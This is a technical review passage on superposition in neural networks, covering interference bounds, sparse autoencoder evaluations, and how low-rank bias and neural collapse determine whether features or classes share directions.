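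In the same experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, and the directions of the other four moved toward it. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. So superposition doesn't guarantee that a network keeps every feature, even in the model that best demonstrates it.

Elhage and colleagues warn that these shapes may be partly specific to the toy model, and Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a different objective forms one large shared block instead of small polygons. The trade-off between dropping features and letting them interfere depends less on these details than on how much room the features have, and there is a general bound on that room.

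### Interference falls with every dimension used

Let the columns of W be d feature directions of length 1 that span r dimensions, so W has rank r. Let λ₁, …, λᵣ be the squares of its nonzero singular values. They add up to the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is d because each column has length 1.

The overlaps are the entries of WᵀW, a matrix whose nonzero singular values are λ₁, …, λᵣ. Its squared entries therefore add up to Σλₖ². The d entries on the diagonal are all 1 and contribute d, and the rest of the sum comes from overlaps between different features:

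Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² = Σλₖ² − d.

Among r numbers with a fixed sum d, the sum of squares is smallest when all of them equal d/r. It is then r·(d/r)² = d²/r. Therefore

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ d²/r − d = d(d − r)/r.

The sum counts every pair of features twice. Shi and colleagues give the bound for r = m, when the directions span the whole layer. The sum equals the bound exactly when the directions weight all r dimensions equally, an arrangement called a tight frame. In the pentagon, which is a tight frame, each direction has squared overlaps of 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655 with the other four. These add up to 1.5, so the sum over all five directions is 7.5.

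The table gives the bound for five features and the error of the best possible linear readout, which may use different directions from those that store the features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, Shi and colleagues derive that this error is at least d − r.

| Dimensions used, r | Smallest total squared overlap | Error of the best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 3 |
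| 3 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each added dimension lowers both numbers. Going from r to r + 1 dimensions lowers the smallest possible total overlap by d²/(r(r + 1)), so the first few dimensions help most. With many more features than dimensions, each feature's total squared overlap with the others is at least about d/r, and halving the rank roughly doubles this minimum.

A dimension reduces interference only to the extent that the directions use it. Suppose five directions span three dimensions with λ = 2.4, 2.4 and 0.2. Their rank is 3, but their total squared overlap is 6.56, much closer to the minimum for two dimensions than for three. A network with a few dominant singular values and many weak ones therefore loses most of the reduction in interference that its rank would allow.

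The bound does not depend on the sign of an overlap, so it is the same for the earlier codes [1, −1] and [1, 1], although only the first is useful to a ReLU decoder. A larger total overlap can also do less harm than a smaller one if the overlapping features never occur together.

For the toy autoencoder, a simpler argument avoids this problem. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, so a model that uses r of its m dimensions computes exactly what a model of width r could compute. Every result about the width of a toy autoencoder therefore also applies to the rank it uses. Any arrangement in r dimensions also fits into r + 1, with the extra dimension left empty, so the lowest error the model can reach never rises with the rank, whatever the signs of the overlaps.

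### Fractions of a dimension

The total overlap does not show how the features divide the space among themselves. For this, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature with a dimension of its own has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D = 1/2. In a triangle it is 2/3, in a tetrahedron 3/4 and in a pentagon 2/5, which is always the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them.

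Elhage and colleagues computed these fractions for models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The fractions clustered at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 2/5 and 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions), and at 0 for dropped features, although they could have taken any value between 0 and 1. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of p.

The fractions can add up to no more than the rank of W, a result that Shi and colleagues credit to Scherlis and colleagues (2022). One short proof uses the matrix G = WᵀW and the projection P onto the r-dimensional space that the columns of G span. Projecting G onto this space leaves it unchanged, so G = PG. The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² is therefore the inner product of column i of P and column i of G. The squared length of the first column is Pᵢᵢ, and that of the second is Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩². Since an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths,

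‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ Pᵢᵢ · Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

which means that Dᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, so the Dᵢ add up to at most r.

If a layer represents 400 features with rank 30, each feature gets at most 0.075 of a dimension on average. With rank 10, each gets at most 0.025. Lower rank therefore leaves less room for each feature, but these fractions do not show how little room is too little. Shi and colleagues stress that the fractions describe how the directions are arranged and do not measure how accurately a decoder recovers the features.

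Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when features should share dimensions, in a model with a quadratic loss and independent features. This depends on each feature's kurtosis, which is its average fourth power divided by the square of its average square, after shifting its mean to zero. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. The best allocation gives features of intermediate importance fractions of a dimension if kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian, but gives every feature either a whole dimension or nothing if it is below 3. An on/off feature that is active with probability p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 when p is below about 0.21, so sharing can be the best choice for features rarer than that.

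### When every feature fits

Two analyses from 2026 extend these results to large numbers of features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy autoencoders on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active at a time on average. In narrow models, some features had directions of similar, substantial length and the rest had directions of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width grew, fewer features had directions of almost no length, until every feature had one of substantial length.

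The width at which the last features appear is proportional to E·ln(d/E), where E is the average number of active features. In this experiment the expression equals 265, so the width is 265 times an unspecified factor of order 1. The narrower models were also in superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

The transition depends on whether leaving a feature out or representing it adds more to the loss. Leaving it out adds the same amount at any width m, while representing it adds loss from interference, which falls roughly as 1/m. When there are many features and the layer is much wider than E, the formulas from Guo and colleagues give an interference loss about E·ln(d/E)/(2m) times the loss from leaving the feature out. In this experiment, at a width of 1,000, representing a feature adds about 13 percent as much loss as dropping it. The theory is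 an approximation because it treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but the trained models follow it closely.

When features occur with uneven frequency, the model needs more width, and the most frequent features get directions first. Rank takes the place of width in this model, so training that held W to a rank below the critical value would drop features, starting with the rarest. Above that value, low rank would only add interference. The two claims therefore conflict over rare features only if the rank falls below the critical value, which depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

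Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove results for a simpler task in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Their features are on or off, and the decoder only has to identify which ones are on, not reconstruct any values. Suppose the directions weight all dimensions almost equally and no two overlap much. If the active features are chosen at random, the toy autoencoder's decoder identifies them with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of order m/ln d. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible selection, it covers only up to order √m active features, even when every pair of directions overlaps by the same small amount.

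The two numbers differ because of how interference adds up. Each overlap is about 1/√m. If k active features all push a readout the same way, the interference is about k/√m, which stays small only while k is below order √m. If they push in random directions, the interference is about √(k/m), so k can be much closer to m. With m = 4,096 dimensions and d = 1,000,000 features, √m is 64 and m/ln d is 296, ignoring constant factors.

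The theorems assume the directions are given, so they do not show that training finds them. The first theorem's guarantee depends on the largest singular value of W as well as on the overlaps, so it is weaker for a matrix dominated by a few directions than for one that uses all its dimensions equally.

### Storing features and computing with them

If directions may overlap by up to a fixed amount, the number that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m. A layer therefore needs a width of only order log d to store d features, provided only a few are active at once. A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which requires far more width.

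Adler and Shavit (2024), as reported by Shi and colleagues, bound how large a network must be to compute a given number of features. In their main example, a network receives on/off features and outputs a list of d′ new ones, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on. The same network design must be able to produce these outputs in any order, depending on how its weights are set. They prove that this requires at least on the order of d′·log d′ bits of weights and, if depth and precision are fixed, at least on the order of √(d′·log d′) neurons. They also construct a network that does it with on the order of √d′·log d′ neurons when at most two inputs are active, so the lower bound on neurons is nearly the best possible.

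Most of the lower bound comes from a counting argument. There are d′! ways to order d′ outputs, and each ordering needs its own setting of the weights. For a million outputs, specifying one ordering takes about 18.5 million bits. A layer of m neurons that reads from m others has m² weights, so holding all that information in one layer takes about 4,300 neurons at one bit per weight, or about 1,080 at 16 bits per weight. Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, although they could store exponentially many.

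The same count suggests that low rank limits computing more than storing. An m × m matrix of rank r contains 2mr − r² independent numbers instead of m². If each is stored at fixed precision, the number of features the layer can compute grows with mr instead of m², up to logarithmic factors. But the rank needed to store rare features grows only with the logarithm of their number.

The bound applies to a design that has to handle every ordering, and a network built for one function can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues give the example of a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes all pairwise combinations of its inputs. Because its set of outputs is fixed in advance, it needs fewer neurons than the bound for arbitrary orderings.

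It is also less clear that training finds ways to compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found one case, a small network that learned to compute the absolute values of rare features with shared neurons. Another case is disputed, as Shi and colleagues recount. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It had a lower error than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, which seemed to show that it computed more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the architecture had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixture.

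Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. Under squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to a higher power, such as the fourth, which penalizes large errors more, the network computed all 100 features about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each. In this task, whether training dropped features or packed them together depended on the loss. A result about storage in the toy autoencoder therefore does not necessarily apply to the hidden layers of a network that does more than store features.

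### Overlaps in the output layers of language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model in advance, so *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats every token in the vocabulary as a feature. The model's last matrix, called the output head, has one row for each token. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of that token's row and the final activation vector. There are more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows have to overlap.

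The study covers four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In all four, the average squared overlap between rows, after scaling every row to length 1, falls roughly as 1/m as the width m grows, as expected from the bound above. If d rows use all m dimensions equally, the average is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is about 1/m when d is much larger than m.

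This measurement is also relevant to rank. By the identity above, the average squared overlap is approximately 1/k, where k = d²/Σλₖ² is an effective count of the dimensions that the rows use. A fall as 1/m therefore means that the number of directions the output head uses grows in proportion to its width, which would be surprising if training held that number small and fixed. But a head that used only a tenth of its dimensions at every width would also show overlaps falling as 1/m, at ten times the level, so the trend alone does not rule out a rank well below the width.

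The second piece of evidence is how the models' prediction error falls with width. The study fits the error as C/m^α plus a constant, where m is the width and the constant is the error that width cannot remove, and finds α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47 percent of the width-dependent error. An estimate derived from the published scaling of another model family, Chinchilla, gives α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

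The study adjusted weight decay to produce two regimes in the toy autoencoder, and the exponent differs sharply between them. When the model represents all features and lets them overlap, the error falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it represents only the most frequent features, the exponent depends on the frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the exponent is about a − 1. For tokens, a is close to 1, so a model that dropped rare tokens should gain very little from extra width. The measured exponent is much closer to the prediction for superposition, though it is below 1 by a little more than twice the stated uncertainty.

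However, much of the result depends on the assumption that tokens are features. The designers made the vocabulary larger than the width, and any matrix with that many nonzero rows would have some that overlap. The overlaps are consistent with superposition, but random rows with no learned structure would show the same 1/m trend. Shi and colleagues point out that the study does not measure the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers usually search for features.

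The fitted exponent also cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth, because larger models in these families are both wider and deeper. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* acknowledges that the form of the depth effect is unknown and reconciles the exponent with the theory by assuming that the two effects are similar in size. The exponent's match with the theory supports superposition as one explanation of how error scales with width, but other mechanisms could also produce an exponent near 1.

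### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer evidence from the intermediate layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the vectors accurately, with a penalty or limit on how many directions it uses at once. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the directions in the dictionary should be the network's features, and there should be many more of them than dimensions.

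The dictionaries are large. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions for individual layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses open dictionaries for several model families. These dictionaries each hold between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand directions, with hundreds active at a time. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted millions of directions from the hidden layers of language models.

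The researcher chooses the length of the list before training, so these numbers do not measure how many features the network holds. The researcher usually also chooses the number of active directions, which He and colleagues set to 80 or 160. A longer list can also split the same feature into more pieces. On the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, He and colleagues found that the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one. They suggest that it had split stable features into finer and less consistent parts.

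Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more serious doubt, which is whether the learned directions matter much at all. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some part stays random. One version keeps every dictionary direction exactly where it started. Another lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. In a third, the inputs that activate each direction are largely fixed by random weights. The dictionaries had 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, which is 32 times the width of the layer in both cases. The headline scores were close:

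| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well verbal descriptions of the directions predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests therefore does not establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features. But the version with the cosine limit can still learn a good deal, because a limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn about 37 degrees from its start. The Gemma layer has 2,304 dimensions, so if the 73,728 starting directions are spread uniformly, the one nearest a given feature typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. This is far above chance, so the comparison casts more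 doubt on the tests than on the existence of directions worth finding.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated the activations, which had 100 dimensions, from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally frequent, one type, called TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about two thirds of the variance. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, all four types reconstructed 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent.

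This layer was crowded because its width was almost exactly E·ln(d/E), about 101, which sets the scale for the width at which every feature fits. For the Gemma layer, with 160 of 73,728 directions active, E·ln(d/E) is about 980, well below the width of 2,304. Real layers might therefore be easier to decompose than this one, if the dictionary sizes are anywhere near the true number of features.

The artificial activations were built with superposition, so the sparse autoencoders' failure to recover their features is no evidence against it. The failure does show that sparse autoencoders can miss most of the features in a layer. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent, and they missed nearly all the rare ones.

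## The view that low rank makes features share directions

Low rank may cause superposition rather than prevent it. Suppose a penalty on the weights leads a network to use only r dimensions in some layer. If the task requires the network to distinguish d things, and d is larger than r, the directions that represent them have to overlap. This argument assumes that the network keeps distinguishing all d things. The most detailed evidence that networks can do so comes from classifiers, where the d things are classes.

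### Ten classes in five dimensions

Late in training, image classifiers often show neural collapse, in which all images of a class produce nearly the same activation vector and the class vectors spread out symmetrically. When the pattern extends to earlier layers, researchers call it deep neural collapse. If the layers have no bias vectors, the symmetric arrangement gives each of the K classes its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so the rank is K. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, showed that weight decay often favors a lower-rank arrangement in which classes share directions.

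Their model covers only the last L layers. A matrix H of free variables, with one column for each training example, replaces everything before them, as if the earlier layers could send each image to any point at all. Training chooses H and the weights to minimize

(1/2N)·‖W_L ReLU(W_{L−1} ⋯ ReLU(W₁H)) − Y‖² + ½λ(‖H‖² + ‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖²),

where N is the number of examples and each column of Y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The model also allows a different λ for each matrix. All classes have the same number of examples.

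The lower-rank arrangement assigns each class to an edge of a graph with r points, in which every pair of points is connected. The graph has r(r − 1)/2 edges, so five points give ten classes, written {1,2}, {1,3} and so on up to {4,5}. The hidden layers need only one type of neuron for each point, and a class activates the neurons for its two points. Class {1,2} therefore has the activation vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and class {1,3} has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). No entry is negative, so the ReLU has no effect, and each layer passes five numbers on to the next.

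The last hidden layer has to separate the ten classes again. It has one type of neuron for each class. Each type subtracts the values for its class's two points and adds the values for the other three. The table shows the neuron for class {1,2}, ignoring scale.

| Class of the input | Value before the ReLU | Value after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} itself | −2 | 0 |
| The six classes that share one point with it, such as {1,3} | 0 | 0 |
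| The three classes that share no point with it, such as {3,4} | 2 | 2 |

Before the ReLU, the ten class vectors have rank 5, because they are linear functions of five numbers. The ReLU replaces −2 with 0, which raises the rank to 10 and lets the output layer compute the label exactly. To compute the score for class {1,2}, the output layer adds one sixth of the sum of neurons {1,2}, {3,4}, {3,5} and {4,5}, and subtracts one twelfth of the sum of the other six. This score is 1 for class {1,2} and 0 for every other class. Neural collapse would need ten dimensions in each of these layers, before and after the ReLU.

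### When sharing costs less

Over several consecutive layers, weight decay roughly penalizes each direction used, as it does in deep linear networks. With K classes, the graph solution is penalized for about √(2K) directions in most layers, whereas neural collapse is penalized for K. For example, the graph solution needs 100 directions for 4,950 classes.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that the graph solution has a lower total loss than neural collapse if every layer is at least K wide and either L is at least 4 and K at least 6, or L is 3 and K at least 10. As K grows, the ratio of the graph solution's loss to that of neural collapse is at most of order K^((3−L)/(2(L+1))), provided that the loss of neural collapse stays below 0.499. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 0.5, so this condition excludes penalties so strong that the collapsed network learns almost nothing. Multiplying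 the number of classes by ten lowers the bound by about 21 percent when L = 4, where the exponent is −1/10, and by half when L = 9, where it is −3/10. When L = 3, the exponent is zero and the bound does not shrink, but they still computed a large gap between the two losses when there are many classes.

The theorem shows that neural collapse is not the best solution, but it does not show that the graph solution is. Experiments suggest that neural collapse stops being optimal with even fewer classes, at three when L is at least 4 and at seven when L is 3. Earlier proofs show that it is optimal for two classes or two layers. Part of neural collapse still holds in the larger problems, since all examples of a class have the same activation vector in the last hidden layer at every optimum of the model. The penalty therefore removes variation within classes but can leave the differences between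 classes intact, as the argument for sharing requires.

### What trained networks do

Gradient descent often finds such solutions. Súkeník and colleagues trained the model with four layers, ten classes and a width of 30. The final loss was lower than that of neural collapse and close to that of the graph solution. Within each run, all the intermediate layers had the same rank, which was between 5 and 8. In a few runs, the angles between the class vectors matched the graph construction exactly. With up to five layers and 30 classes, the rank typically stayed low until the last ReLU raised it to K.

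They then attached a few fully connected layers to ResNet-20, a small image network. When they penalized only those layers and their input, as in the model, the class vectors for CIFAR-10 had rank 5 or 6. With ordinary weight decay on all the weights, the rank in the third of five added layers was 8 or 9 for CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 for MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset. The weight decay was large, at 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST. With much weaker decay on CIFAR-10, the class vectors kept their full rank.

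Three training choices mattered:

- **Weight decay.** Stronger decay lowered the rank. With very weak decay, the model sometimes reached neural collapse, and with very strong decay it never did.
- **Learning rate.** Higher rates lowered the rank when the penalty followed the model. With ordinary weight decay, there was no clear relation, because training diverged at high rates.
- **Width.** Narrow layers made low-rank solutions more likely, and wide ones made neural collapse more likely. Wider models therefore often ended with a higher loss, although they could represent everything the narrower ones could.

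The view that low rank makes features share directions is hard to reconcile with the effect of width. Modern networks are wide, and in this model extra width leads gradient descent away from the solutions with shared directions.

### Why the higher-rank solution persists

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, explain why networks reach neural collapse even when it is not optimal. They mostly study linear layers, again with free inputs, trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others, whereas squared error is minimized when the scores are exactly one and zero. Cross-entropy therefore allows an even lower rank. Two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, because if the K class vectors are evenly spaced on a circle and each class's score is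 the inner product with its own vector, the correct class always scores highest.

On the circle, neighboring classes get similar scores. With ten classes and vectors of length 1, the correct class leads its neighbors by only 0.19. To increase the lead, the network has to scale up its scores, which requires larger weights. Garrod and Keating also study an arrangement in which classes form opposite pairs and each pair has its own dimension, as in the toy autoencoder.

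The table compares the three arrangements for ten classes with one example each. It gives the smallest squared norm per matrix that lets linear layers make the correct class lead every other class by at least 5. The count of matrices includes the free inputs.

| Arrangement | Rank of the scores | 2 matrices | 4 matrices | 10 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 45 | 20.1 | 12.4 |
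| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 50 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Ten points on a circle | 2 | 262 | 22.9 | 5.3 |

Neural collapse has the lowest penalty with two matrices, the opposite pairs with four, and the circle with ten. General theorems by Garrod and Keating fit this pattern. They prove that neural collapse cannot be optimal in the linear model with at least four classes and three layers, or six classes and two layers. They also prove that, if the penalty weakens fast enough as depth grows, all but at most two singular values of the best scores shrink exponentially with depth relative to the overall size of the scores. Under a technical assumption, a similar argument shows that neural collapse cannot be optimal in deeper ReLU models.

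Gradient descent can still settle on neural collapse, however. When the penalty is weak, some collapsed solutions are points where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction. Collapsed solutions also correspond to a larger set of weight settings as the network gets wider. Rotating the hidden directions within each layer changes the weights but not the scores, and in a wide layer, a solution that uses more directions can be rotated in more ways. In the limit of infinite width, with K classes, the set of weight settings for a collapsed solution has (K − 1)/r times as many dimensions as the set for a solution of rank r. For ten classes and rank 5, this ratio is 1.8.

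In their experiments with ten classes, neural collapse became more frequent as the width increased, and tended to do so as the penalty weakened. Weakening the penalty also shrinks the difference in loss between the two kinds of solution, because both losses approach zero. Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic. Training does not necessarily reach a larger set of solutions more often, and they did not analyze how the optimizer or the starting weights affect the outcome.

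Both analyses assume that every layer is at least as wide as the number of classes, so the network could have given every class its own direction. Sharing in these models therefore comes from the penalty. But in a language model's output head, directions must overlap even without any preference for low rank.

### The rank-one limit

The two classifier models let the network place its inputs freely, while Jacot's theory of bottleneck rank covers the whole network, with a nonlinear step after every hidden layer. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be computed by passing through only k numbers between input and output. Jacot proves that as the depth L grows, the representation cost per layer, R(f)/L, approaches a value between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank, and conjectures that this limit equals the bottleneck rank.

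The upper bound comes from building a network in three parts. The first few layers compress the input to k numbers, the last few compute the output from them, and the layers in between copy the k numbers. Copying k numbers takes a matrix with k ones on its diagonal, whose squared norm is k. Adding layers lengthens only the copying part, so the total squared norm of a network with L layers is about kL plus a constant. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. It calls the norm needed for copying the "cost of identity" and treats it as a force that pushes networks toward low-dimensional representations.

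A very deep network can reduce k to 1 on any finite dataset. It can project the N training inputs onto a line, keeping different inputs at different points, then use a function with enough bends to map each point to its required output. The penalty for this network is L plus a constant C_N that depends on the training data. Any optimum of the error plus penalty therefore has a penalty of at most 1 + C_N/L per layer, so the second singular value of its Jacobian is at most ((1 + C_N/L)/2)^(L/2) at every input. With C_N = 10 and L = 40, this bound is below 0.0001. Some hidden layer must also have activations close to rank one.

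This is the most extreme form of sharing, but it requires steep functions. If the true function has rank k, its outputs fill a k-dimensional region, and a curve through N random points in that region has length of order N^(1−1/k). The network has to trace this curve while its input varies over a bounded range, so a longer curve requires a steeper function. For k = 2, a million examples make the curve about 30 times as long as a thousand do. Steeper functions need larger weights, so the weight penalty for the rank-one solution grows with the dataset, while the penalty for the true function is at most about kL plus a constant that does not depend on N.

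There is therefore a range of depths at which the network can recover the true rank. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, makes the trade-off more precise by expanding the cost for large L:

R(f) ≈ L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f).

The first term, R⁽⁰⁾, measures rank, and the second, R⁽¹⁾, measures how irregular the function is. At inputs where the Jacobian has rank R⁽⁰⁾(f), R⁽¹⁾(f) is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values. For a rank-one function that fits the data, R⁽¹⁾ grows with N at least as fast as 2(1 − 1/k)·ln N. If k = 2, the rank-one solution is favored over the true function only when the depth L exceeds about ln N plus a constant, so going from a thousand to a million examples raises this threshold by at least about seven layers.

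In practice, training seems to avoid the rank-one solution. Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a rank-4 function, and the activations in the middle layers had approximately rank 4. Even with very deep networks, he found no solution that fitted the data with less than the true rank. In later experiments, on data with a best rank of 2, deeper networks reached lower ranks, but beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero. Jacot also saw very deep networks reach a rank too low to fit the data. These networks lost distinctions instead of representing them in shared directions, which is evidence that a shortage of directions does not always lead to sharing.

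### Rank and the number of active features

The bottleneck rank can be much lower than the number of features. Suppose d features can take any positive strength, but at most k are active at once. Then 2k dimensions are enough to represent them, however large d is. Two different inputs together involve at most 2k features, so they can have the same activation vector only if the directions of those features are linearly dependent. If the feature directions are in general position, any 2k of them are linearly independent in 2k dimensions. Different inputs therefore have different activation vectors, and a piecewise linear decoder can recover every feature.

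Jacot's theorem then implies that the minimum squared parameter norm per layer for copying such features in a very deep network is between k and 2k, not d. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a network can have both low rank and superposition. When features are sparse, they can pass through a low-dimensional bottleneck and many of them can still be recovered.

The difficulty is again that the decoder must be steep. If only one feature is active at a time, two dimensions can hold a thousand directions evenly spaced around a circle. But neighboring directions are then only 0.36 degrees apart, so the decoder must respond very differently to almost identical activation vectors. On/off features in one dimension show the trade-off even more clearly. The code h = (f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃)/7 gives each of the eight combinations of three features a different value of h. To read f₁, a decoder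 has to switch between 0 and 1 seven times as h goes from 0 to 1, so its slope must reach at least 7. For ten features, the same method requires a slope of at least 1,023.

These codes assume a noiseless activation vector and at most k active features. They show what a sufficiently complicated decoder could recover, but a trained network may not learn such a code. More dimensions allow a smoother decoder, which Jacot's second term rewards, so the penalty does not simply favor the smallest possible rank.

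### Collapsed graph networks

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, found cases in which a low-dimensional hidden space forced features to share directions. A graph neural network takes a set of connected nodes as input. Each layer updates each node's activation vector using its neighbors' vectors, and a final pooling step combines the nodes' vectors into one vector for the whole graph.

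The main task in Pertl and colleagues' work uses chains of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types with probability 0.9 and no type otherwise. The network has to output every type that appears on two adjacent nodes, so there are 16 labels, and several can apply to the same chain. They counted a label as learned if the network detected it in at least half of the chains that carried only that label and confused it with another label in fewer than half of them. They took the average pooled vector for those chains as the label's direction.

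The rank was measured by stacking the pooled vectors of many chains into a matrix and counting the singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest. In some runs, the rank rose to 16, the full width of the layer. In others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of labels the network had learned, although accuracy could remain high. Small singular values sometimes rose briefly and then fell back. When the rank was below the number of learned labels, the label directions had to overlap, because they lie in the space that the pooled vectors span.

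Pertl and colleagues set weight decay to zero in every run on this task, so it did not cause this collapse. They propose two other causes. First, if a neuron's value just before the last ReLU is negative for every chain, the ReLU always sets it to zero, and that dimension disappears. Replacing the last ReLU with a leaky ReLU made such dead neurons much less common. Second, the loss is lower when label directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Moving one label into a new perpendicular dimension would bring it back to 90 degrees from the others and raise the loss, so training tends not to do this.

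The preference for wide angles can explain a small loss of rank better than a large one. At most r + 1 directions in r dimensions can all be more than 90 degrees apart, so 16 labels would need at least 15 dimensions. If angles of exactly 90 degrees are also allowed, the 16 labels would still need at least 8 dimensions. Dead neurons or some other mechanism must account for ranks below 8.

Features also overlapped when the network had plenty of dimensions. In another task, networks with 16 dimensions had to detect rings of three to six nodes, and Pertl and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the node vectors for each ring size. In 88 percent of runs with one common architecture and average pooling, at least one pair of probe directions had a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how the layers combine information from neighbors, since detectors for rings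 of similar size need many of the same short paths. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that low rank caused the sharing. The leaky ReLU experiment is closer to a causal test because it changes the nonlinear step that removes dimensions, but it also changes how the rest of the layer behaves.

### Do mutually exclusive classes count as features?

Each input to the classifier models contains exactly one class. Whether the models' solutions count as superposition depends on whether mutually exclusive classes count as features. Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder recover the features.

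The graph code for ten classes meets both conditions. Each class vector has a cosine of 1/2 with six others, and the last two layers recover the labels. A linear decoder explains only 4/9 of the variance of each label, whereas a nonlinear one explains all of it, so under a strict tolerance this is non-linear superposition. The ten classes outnumber the dimensions in use, but the superposition hypothesis also requires them to outnumber the dimensions available, and they don't, because the theorem assumes a width of at least ten.

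The recovery condition is also easy to satisfy when classes exclude one another. A decoder only has to distinguish ten points, and it can do this with any ten different points, even on a line. If up to two of ten features can be present at once, it has to distinguish 56 combinations, including the case where none is present.

The graph code cannot always distinguish combinations of classes. Suppose an image contains two objects from different classes, and its activation vector is the sum of the two class vectors. Classes {1,2} and {3,4} sum to (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), as do {1,3} and {2,4}, and {1,4} and {2,3}, so no decoder can determine from this sum which pair is present. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, 15 are ambiguous in this way. In the other 30, the two classes share a point and their sum is unique.

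Five opposite pairs also hold ten features in five dimensions, but only 5 of the 45 two-feature combinations are ambiguous. The difference between the two codes is larger with the toy autoencoder's decoder, which reads each feature along its own direction and subtracts a threshold. With the graph code, any threshold that works for single classes produces a false detection for all 45 combinations, while with opposite pairs the decoder fails only for the 5 that cancel. Training on inputs with one class at a time does not favor the code that handles combinations better.

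Ivanitskiy and colleagues note "certain qualitative similarities" between neural collapse and superposition but regard them as distinct phenomena, contrary to what the two-part definition suggests. They do not explain why, but their description of superposition provides a possible reason. They say superposition requires many more features than neurons, and many more patterns of active features than features. Mutually exclusive classes fail the second requirement, because K classes produce only K patterns. In the classifier theorems they also fail the first, because each layer has at least K neurons.

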